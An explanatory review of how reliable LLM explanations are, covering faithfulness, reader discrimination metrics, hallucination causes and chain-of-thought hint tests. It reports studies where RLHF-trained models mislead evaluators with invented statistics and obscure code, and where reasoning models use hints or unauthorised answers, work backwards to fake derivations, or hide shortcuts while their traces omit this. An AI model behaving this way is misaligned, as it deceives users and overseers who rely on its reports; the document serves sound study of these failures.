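# How reliable and useful LLM explanations are for readers who must tell good ones from bad

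## What is an LLM explanation, and what makes one good?

Large language models (LLMs) are the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them to explain things such as why the sky is blue, what a clause in a lease means, or whether two medicines are safe to take together, and get several fluent paragraphs within seconds. These readers usually cannot check the explanation, because someone who could would often not have needed to ask.

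*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) starts from the premise that users struggle to tell good LLM explanations from bad ones, and so it presents a rubric, or list of marking criteria. But both "good" and "explanation" have several meanings here.

### Kinds of explanation

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a request to solve the equation 2x + 5 = 15. The model answers x = 5 and adds that one subtracts 5 from both sides and then divides by 2. A pupil can read that sentence as a lesson in algebra, which makes it an explanation of the subject. A pupil who only wants to know whether to copy down x = 5 can read the same sentence as a justification, a reason to accept the answer. Someone curious about the model can read it as a self-explanation, an account of why the model gave that answer. The algebra is sound, and anyone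 can confirm the answer by putting 5 back into the equation. But nobody can tell from the sentence whether the model subtracted and divided, reproduced a similar worked example, or did something that has no name in school algebra.

Miller (2017) makes the same distinction in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller says a justification shows why a decision is good but doesn't have to describe how anyone reached it.

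Self-explanations come in several forms. A model can write out its steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. It can also point to the words that mattered. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that labels the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and picks out "boring". Or it can offer a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome. Here, the model might say that the label would have been positive if the review had said "great" instead of "boring". An advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the model can test them.

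Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects to calling LLMs' accounts of their own output "explanations", because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind that output. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" instead, to mark that they come from outside that process. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, explain that a model generates its self-explanation in the same way as it generated the answer, with no access to information about how the answer came about. This argument is based on how the systems work, and a model's account might still match its behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this by having models propose edits to an input that would flip their own decision. Larger models were better at proposing edits that did flip it. The study still concludes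 that such edits are evidence about behaviour and give no direct access to internal reasoning.

Many current models write at length before they answer, and this earlier text is called the reasoning trace. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains in a blog post that the trace is ordinary text, separated from the final answer by special markers. Most users never see it. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, reveal their traces, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

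A post-hoc explanation is meant to justify an answer that has already been given. It can come from a different model than the answer did. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek R1 answered exam questions and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation usually argues only for the answer, but a two-sided one also argues against it.

### True, faithful, convincing, useful

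Correctness is whether an explanation's statements are true and its steps valid. Faithfulness is whether a model's explanation of its own answer names what actually produced that answer. Plausibility is how convincing readers find an explanation, whether or not it is true. Usefulness is whether people judge, decide or learn better with the explanation than without it. The usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many researchers conflated the two.

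Suppose a child asks whether 91 is prime, and the model correctly answers no. It might explain that the digits of 91 sum to 10, which is not prime. This reason is worthless, since 19 has the same digit sum and is prime, but a child could easily believe it because it sounds like the real rule for dividing by 3. The model might instead explain that 2 to the power of 90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, and would leave 1 if 91 were prime. That is a valid proof, but the child can't use it. Or the model might explain that 91 is 7 times 13, which the child can check on paper in a minute.

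None of this shows whether the explanation is faithful. If the model answered no because its training text contained many warnings that 91 looks prime but isn't, then "7 times 13" is correct, plausible and useful, but unfaithful. If the model actually relied on digit sums, then the digit-sum explanation is faithful, even though it is worthless as a reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about wrong answers, where an explanation can accurately report the bad reasoning behind the answer. An engineer trying to repair the model would want that explanation.

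Plausibility, like usefulness, depends on the reader. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a lay reader finds a diagnosis convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor reading the same text spots flawed reasoning or an invented fact. Explanations can also become more plausible while becoming less faithful. In the study of counterfactual self-explanations, one way of prompting the models with rationales made their proposed edits smaller and closer to the evidence humans would cite, but also less faithful.

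Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful to be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that it need not be. The system highlights parts of a text that supposedly drove its decision, but it highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the system when it highlights punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system works. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Sarkar thinks unfaithful explanations can still be valuable as prompts for critical thinking.

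Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask what the reader wants to do. The child wants to know about 91, so "7 times 13" is enough, whatever happened inside the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's other example, a judge sees a model's prediction that an offender will commit another crime, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. The judge's decision depends on how the model works, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge. Researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, but all of them are open to dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will pass a strict test, and would rather grade faithfulness by degree.

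### What people look for in an explanation

Psychologists and philosophers studied what makes an explanation satisfying long before LLMs existed, and Miller draws four findings from their work. First, people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since the heat is a reason to do either. Second, people want one or two causes, selected from the many that contributed. Third, they want causes more than statistics. A student who asks why they got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. Fourth, explanation is social, in that the explainer fits it to what they think the listener already believes.

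The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger illustrates the last point. On the usual account, faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the explosion. "Faulty seals" is the better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted and most shuttles do not have faulty seals. Miller notes that this holds even though the oxygen was certain and the seals were only likely. So a good explanation must be true, but truth is not sufficient. A footnote weakens the truth requirement by counting facts that the listener only considers likely, and many false things seem likely to someone new to a subject.

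The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2016), in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, reviews experiments on two further preferences, for simplicity and for breadth. In one experiment, participants had to explain why a woman called Cheryl had nausea, weight gain and fatigue. Either she had a stomach virus, had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis, or she was pregnant. Participants strongly favoured pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms with a single assumption. This choice might simply reflect probability, since three separate causes are usually less likely than one, so later experiments gave participants information about how common each disease was. When the simple and complex explanations were equally likely, most people still chose the simple one, and a majority switched only when the complex one was ten times as likely. People who chose an unlikely simple explanation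 also tended to overstate afterwards how often they had seen the disease it named.

This preference for simplicity has limits. When experimenters told people how probable each explanation was, they chose the likelier one, so people seem to rely on simplicity when they lack better evidence. Readers who cannot check an explanation are in that position. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* also questions whether people respond to the number of causes, and suggests that they may prefer whatever is easier to process. If so, fluent writing could make an explanation seem somewhat better than its content warrants.

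LLM explanations have several of the features that people like. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, found that model-written explanations are selective and often contain illustrations, and are less often subjective or misleading. But an explanation can be selective, simple, broad and causal and still be wrong. These features may be a fair guide to quality when the explainer is a person who knows the subject, but they don't show whether an explainer knows it.

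*A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) starts from the counterfactual idea that an explanation cites something without which the outcome would have been different. Its definition also takes into account the listener's prior belief in each fact the explainer could offer. The Challenger disaster shows why something like this is necessary. If either the oxygen or the faulty seals had been absent, the shuttle would not have exploded, so choosing between the two explanations depends on what the listener already believes. An explanation's quality therefore depends on the listener as well as the text. The same paragraph may be a good explanation for a nurse and a poor one for the patient, and an LLM often has only a line or two from which to guess who is asking.

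What the listener believes is still only half of it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, describe a man called Bob who asks why a house burned down. Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there had been no rain. What he does not know is which of these causes fires. "It had a thatched roof" is then an excellent answer, although it tells him a fact he already had, because from it he learns what thatch does. Harding and colleagues therefore measure an explanation by what it does for the listener's goals:

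goodness = expected reward of the listener's choices after hearing the explanation − expected reward before

Suppose Bob can afford either a new roof for his cottage or a sprinkler, and only the roof would prevent a fire. Without an explanation, he would choose by tossing a coin. If a prevented fire scores 1 and a fire scores 0, his expected reward is 0.5. A true explanation raises it to 1, so the explanation's goodness is the increase, 0.5. If he instead believed an explanation that blamed the dry weather, he would buy the sprinkler and his expected reward would fall to 0, for a goodness of −0.5. In Harding and colleagues' model, this second case should rarely arise because the speaker knows the facts and wants to help. Readers of LLM output can't assume that the speaker knows the facts.

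### Measuring whether readers can tell

For a reader who cannot check an answer, a useful explanation helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers can count how often it does. For example, a reader might accept or reject each of 100 answers from a model, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong. The numbers below are invented.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
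|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Correct acceptance | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong acceptance | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% | 65% |
| False trust | 45% | 47% | 36% |

Correct acceptance is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and wrong acceptance is the share of wrong ones. A reader who follows the model when it is wrong is guilty of overreliance, so wrong acceptance is a direct count of it. Accuracy is the share of all 100 judgements that are right, including the rejections: with no explanation, 30 right answers accepted plus 25 wrong answers rejected. False trust, in the definition that Palod and colleagues use, looks only at what the reader accepted:

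false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

With no explanation that is 25 out of 55.

Explanation A makes the reader more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. They accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so their accuracy doesn't change. Someone who looked only at correct acceptance would call A a success. With B, the reader accepts 55 answers, the same number as with no explanation, but more of them are right. Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Its simplest measure is correct acceptance minus wrong acceptance, which is 10 points with no explanation, 10 with A and 30 with B.

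No single figure is enough, because each can be misleading. A reader who rejects nearly everything can have very low false trust and get no benefit from the model. Accuracy and false trust also depend on how good the model is. If the model were right 90 times out of 100 and the reader's acceptance rates stayed the same, the reader would judge 75 answers correctly with A and only 69 with B. A would look better because accepting an answer is usually right, and accepting every answer would score 90. False trust would fall below 10% in every column. Palod and colleagues avoided the effect of having mostly right answers by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. The even split makes differences in discrimination easy to see, but it produces much higher false trust than users of a mostly reliable model would experience.

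Calibration is a separate measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy, and it applies to either the model or the reader. A reader with no explanation who says "I'm 55% sure" after every judgement is perfectly calibrated over the 100 answers, but still accepts half of the wrong ones.

Ratings of how far people trust an explanation, or how satisfying they find it, are limited measures of its quality, though they are much easier to collect. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. According to the review *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, people find explanations more satisfying when they think the explanations support useful learning, but they are sometimes wrong about that.

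Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge each AI answer and to rate whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. One-sided post-hoc explanations got the most favourable ratings, 83% against 56.5% for reasoning traces, even though they came from DeepSeek V3, which had not produced the answers. Higher ratings did not consistently go with better judgement. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly; when they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With two-sided explanations, however, they judged 64% correctly when they rated the explanation favourably and about 51% when they rated it unfavourably. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the groups were small (25 people per kind of explanation, eight answers each) and the people who liked an explanation may have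 differed from those who didn't. But if a high rating can go with worse judgement for one kind of text and better judgement for another, ratings cannot replace measuring how often people judge correctly.

The choice of readers matters just as much. Someone who can solve a problem will compare their own answer with the model's and may never look at the explanation. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they knew the answer. Among those who saw no explanation, participants who said they knew the answer judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve the problem. Across all participants, accuracy differed by less than seven points between the experiment's five conditions. With a 33-point gap that explanations did not cause, even a modest number of experts in one group could have hidden the effect the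 experiment was designed to measure.

Complete beginners would also be unsuitable, because a reader who knows no physics finds every physics explanation equally opaque. Palod and colleagues chose high school graduates and gave them science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. They paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement to encourage close reading.

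## Why do LLM explanations contain errors?

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages, and both can put errors into its explanations. In pretraining, they fit a model to a vast collection of text, so that it gives high probability to the kind of thing people write. In post-training, they use test scores and human ratings to adjust the model to answer questions well.

### Training on likely text

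Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Models rarely misspell words because spelling mostly follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. A model can't work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned, but it has processed thousands of sentences that give birthdays, so it is likely to produce a date anyway. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in the autumn.

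The proof links writing to the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements in which half are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then, roughly:

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of the pile that it sorts wrongly

If a birthday did not appear in the training data, the model can't tell the true date from a false one better than chance. It therefore misclassifies about half of such statements, and since its rate of generating false statements is at least roughly twice its misclassification rate, nearly every such birthday it writes will be false. The exact formula subtracts two corrections from the doubled rate. One is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, which is tiny here because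 every birthday has 364 wrong dates. The other measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining.

The same approach gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen exactly once is a good guide to how many were never seen. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a poor imitation of human writing.

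Other mistakes come from how models process text. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, partly because models receive words in chunks called tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a reasoning trace, spelled the word out and found the single D. Models also repeat some of the many falsehoods in their training text.

An explanation has more chances to be wrong than a one-word answer because it makes more claims. If an explanation made 20 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one was false.

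In practice the claims are not independent, because one mistake can lead to more. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then defended with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. For example, a model that opens with "91 is prime" is likely to add that 91 is not divisible by 7, even if it would do the division correctly when asked. Models that write a reasoning trace first should be less prone to this.

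### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests give them no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

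Under right-or-wrong grading, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from a guess and 0 from declining. It should therefore always guess, like a student in an exam. Kalai and colleagues would instead state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question, and charge for errors:

- right answer: 1 point
- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t) points

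With t set at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The same guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much guessing each kind of grading causes. But it also applies to models with search engines. Searching reduces errors, yet a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Tests that mark only the final answer also give a valid derivation the same score as a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer.

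### Training on human approval

Developers often have no reference answers to check explanations against, so they rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to score well with the reward model. Because raters can only mark down the faults they notice, this training can reward explanations with errors that raters miss, as well as correct ones.

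Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a version of Llama 2 that was small even for 2024 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult both the story and the argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a different small model worked. Each task used 250 questions.

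For the story task, the researchers trained the model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

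| | Stories, similar arguments | Stories, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs became more convincing.

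Before training, the story model might start an argument defending answer A and end it defending answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs also became harder to read. One passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and it had an error that was easy to find.

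*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how much of this was due to RLHF. They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models never received the story, so they couldn't check answers against it.

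Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they prompted to write out its steps. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again, the new model learned very little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The other changes, such as the new model or the written steps, therefore also mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the other two versions. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check everything either.

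The check leaves a narrower finding, that training can make wrong explanations more convincing when neither the model nor whoever scores it can find the right answer. The experiment is weak evidence about how often that happens in ordinary RLHF, although Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model improved at the task and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

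### Writing for an average reader

Even a true explanation can fail if it suits someone other than the person who asked. For *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues collected 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had GPT-4 answer each one for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. People acting as educators then read the explanations for 400 of the questions, without knowing the intended reader, and picked the level each one suited.

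GPT-4 wrote 400 explanations for each of three education levels. The raters' majority verdict matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For web explanations that the researchers had chosen to suit each level, covering 40 questions, the verdict matched 79% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the web explanations, since the researchers could reject any text that didn't fit. The raters assigned too many of GPT-4's 1,200 explanations to high school (694) and too few to graduate school (182).

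GPT-4 adjusted its explanations to the reader's level mostly by writing more for advanced readers. Its elementary explanations averaged 4.6 sentences and its graduate ones 8.5, but the average sentence grew only from 18 words to 20. When the prompt named no level, its explanations were slightly harder to read on average than its high school ones, according to a standard readability formula, so they would be a poor default for a ten-year-old.

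In a second study, people judged explanations against their own needs, such as whether the text told them anything new and connected with what they knew. They found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suitable, in relative terms, than the ones from the web, and the gap was widest for more advanced learners. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's tendency to write for a general lay reader. GPT-4 is an old model, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

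### Kinds of error

These causes lead to different kinds of bad explanation, and some are much easier to notice than others.

Invented facts are often the easiest to check. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT named a thesis from Carnegie Mellon in 2002, DeepSeek one from Harvard in 2005, and Llama one from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. A reader could have found the errors in a library catalogue, but a specific title and date give the reader little reason to look.

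An explanation can also reach the right answer by invalid steps. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, so a pupil who checks it on a calculator will trust the method more. But crossing out the threes in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, even though 13/34 is about 0.38. To catch the error, the pupil would have to check the method as well as the answer.

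Other explanations leave out a condition that their claims depend on. For example, "water boils at 100°C" is true at sea level but not on a mountain. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents (models with tools) on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. In a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the relevant paper but used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. A reader who looked up the formulas would have found them in a respectable source.

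An explanation at the wrong level for its reader may contain no false statements. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a graduate-level answer to why the sky is blue, which mentions scattering in proportion to "the inverse fourth power of wavelength". That is true but useless to a child. Readers usually know when they haven't understood such an explanation, though they may blame themselves instead of the explanation.

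Excess length makes the other errors harder to find. In an early study, Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) report in *Writing Better Software Explanations* that ChatGPT's answers often contained incorrect information, but users sometimes still preferred them because they were well written. Wen and colleagues cite Kabir's study as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are wordy.

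Training can encourage wordiness. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues (2023) rewarded a model for answers predicted to get upvotes on Stack Exchange. The model's answers got longer and worse.

### Rarer errors can be harder to catch

Current models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by a benchmarking firm, asks for facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

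hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the percentage of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of the questions correctly, but it guesses far more. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. So it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

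A model with a high hallucination rate can still be right in most of the answers it gives. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 10 and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it guessed on 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. But only 11% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model that gets 40 right, guesses wrongly on 6 and declines 54 has a hallucination rate of only 10%, but 13% of the answers it gives are wrong.

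Developers can change the rate quickly. It fell 38 percentage points from one Gemini version to the next, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Grading has started to change too. Accuracy on this test's 3,000 questions counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, and not guessing counts for another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

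These error rates apply to short factual answers, not to explanations. A model that has to give a date may guess one, but when it writes an explanation, it could leave the date out.

Errors can be very rare on problems that a model can calculate. In TheoPhysEval, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had failed several more, but when they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra's answers were right. They graded only the final answers, so the score doesn't show whether every step was sound.

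The better models' errors were also harder to notice. Chandra and colleagues write that an expert would find some of the weaker models' mistakes obvious, such as the five-dimensional formulas. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, made subtler mistakes. In one case, it took its starting data from a relevant published paper instead of from the problem, which specified different data. A reader who compared the solution with the paper would have seen a perfect match.

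Readers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, though none of these studies tested this. The obvious errors disappear first, so the remaining ones are harder to see. Spot checks also become less informative. A reader who checks ten answers from a model that is wrong 2% of the time has an 82% chance of finding no errors, and may reasonably stop checking. The same reader would almost certainly find an error in ten answers from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which failed 23 of the 50 physics problems.

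Checking an answer can also take far more work than generating it. A typical problem in TheoPhysEval would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. If the expert's result differs from the model's, the expert may be wrong.

A reader can accept fewer wrong answers from a better model even while catching a smaller share of its errors. If a model is wrong 20 times in 100 and the reader catches half of the errors, the reader accepts 10 wrong answers. If a better model is wrong twice in 100 and the reader catches neither error, the reader accepts only two, although the share of errors accepted has risen from 50% to 100%.

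## Do models' explanations show how they reached their answers?

A reader who cannot check a model's answer might judge it by the model's account of how it got there. The answer is probably safe to rely on if the steps seem sensible, but not if one of them is absurd. This only works if the account is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached the answer.

Many researchers assume that a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that discuss models' written-out reasoning steps. It classified 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on those steps as a record of what the model did.

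### The hint test

The best-known check on faithfulness goes like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations in those cases mention the hint.

Only the hint changed, so it probably caused the switch. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint therefore omits something that decided the answer.

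Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a Qwen model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It correctly chose Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam when they added that a Stanford professor thought that was the answer. An explanation passes their test if it mentions the professor's influence, for example by noting that Mississippian seems the best fit but the professor's choice deserves respect. An explanation that just states that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds and known for their maize and squash fails, and would mislead readers about both the Hohokam and how the model reached its answer.

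Models also switch answers for no clear reason about 1–5% of the time. Chua and Evans therefore chose hints that made reasoning models switch more often than that, usually in 10–30% of cases.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They put solved questions in the prompt and arranged the options so that the right answer was always the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever answer they had picked.

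In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) interprets Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a test that the simplest account of chain of thought (CoT) fails. In that account, a model reads the question, writes its steps and gets its answer from the steps alone, so a pattern that didn't affect the steps could not change the answer.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 came before reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, ranging from a professor's opinion to fake metadata that contained the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For a group of hints that included a message that the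 model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

A model's written reasoning can look honest even when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. When researchers examined its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from 4 to produce the 0.8 that would lead there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions cases where models wrote that they saw no hints in the question while using them.

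Anthropic trained models on quizzes with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for choosing those answers. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most versions of the quiz they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Why the rates vary

A few months before Anthropic's study, Chua and Evans found that when the hint was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek V3. They found much lower rates for other hints, so the 59% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 39%, which is an average over several kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later found a higher average for R1 than either figure.

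| Hint | Study | How often R1 mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Average over six types | Anthropic | 39% |
| A professor's opinion | Chua and Evans | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | Chua and Evans | 34% |
| A black square beside one option | Chua and Evans | 25% |
| An answer inserted as if R1 had already given it | Chua and Evans | 6% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Chua and Evans | near 0% |
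| Average over five types | Young | 74.8% |

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains the gap between R1 and V3. Training rewarded R1 mostly for correct final answers, whatever its trace contained. Developers usually train non-reasoning models with a reward model that also scores the written steps, and it may score a tidy argument higher than one that defers to a professor. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of traces that gave the same answer to the same question. Excluding ties, it gave the higher score to the trace that didn't mention the hint in 63–71% of pairs. Always picking the shorter trace would have selected the one that didn't mention the hint even more often. Telling non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

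Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its trace. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to an extract quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Training that rewards only the final answer does not solve the problem either. When Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way on hard mathematics and coding problems, the model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, even with much more training.

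Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. The models mentioned hints about a stolen answer key most often (79.4%) and hints claiming they had given the same answer before least often (35.5%).

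Young gives three possible reasons why R1 did so much better than in Anthropic's tests. The hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since then, and the model judge may have used a looser standard for what counts as a mention. The judging method alone can change the results a lot. A method that mostly searched for telltale phrases counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging a professor's opinion, while a model judge used to assess whether the trace depended on that opinion counted 53.9%.

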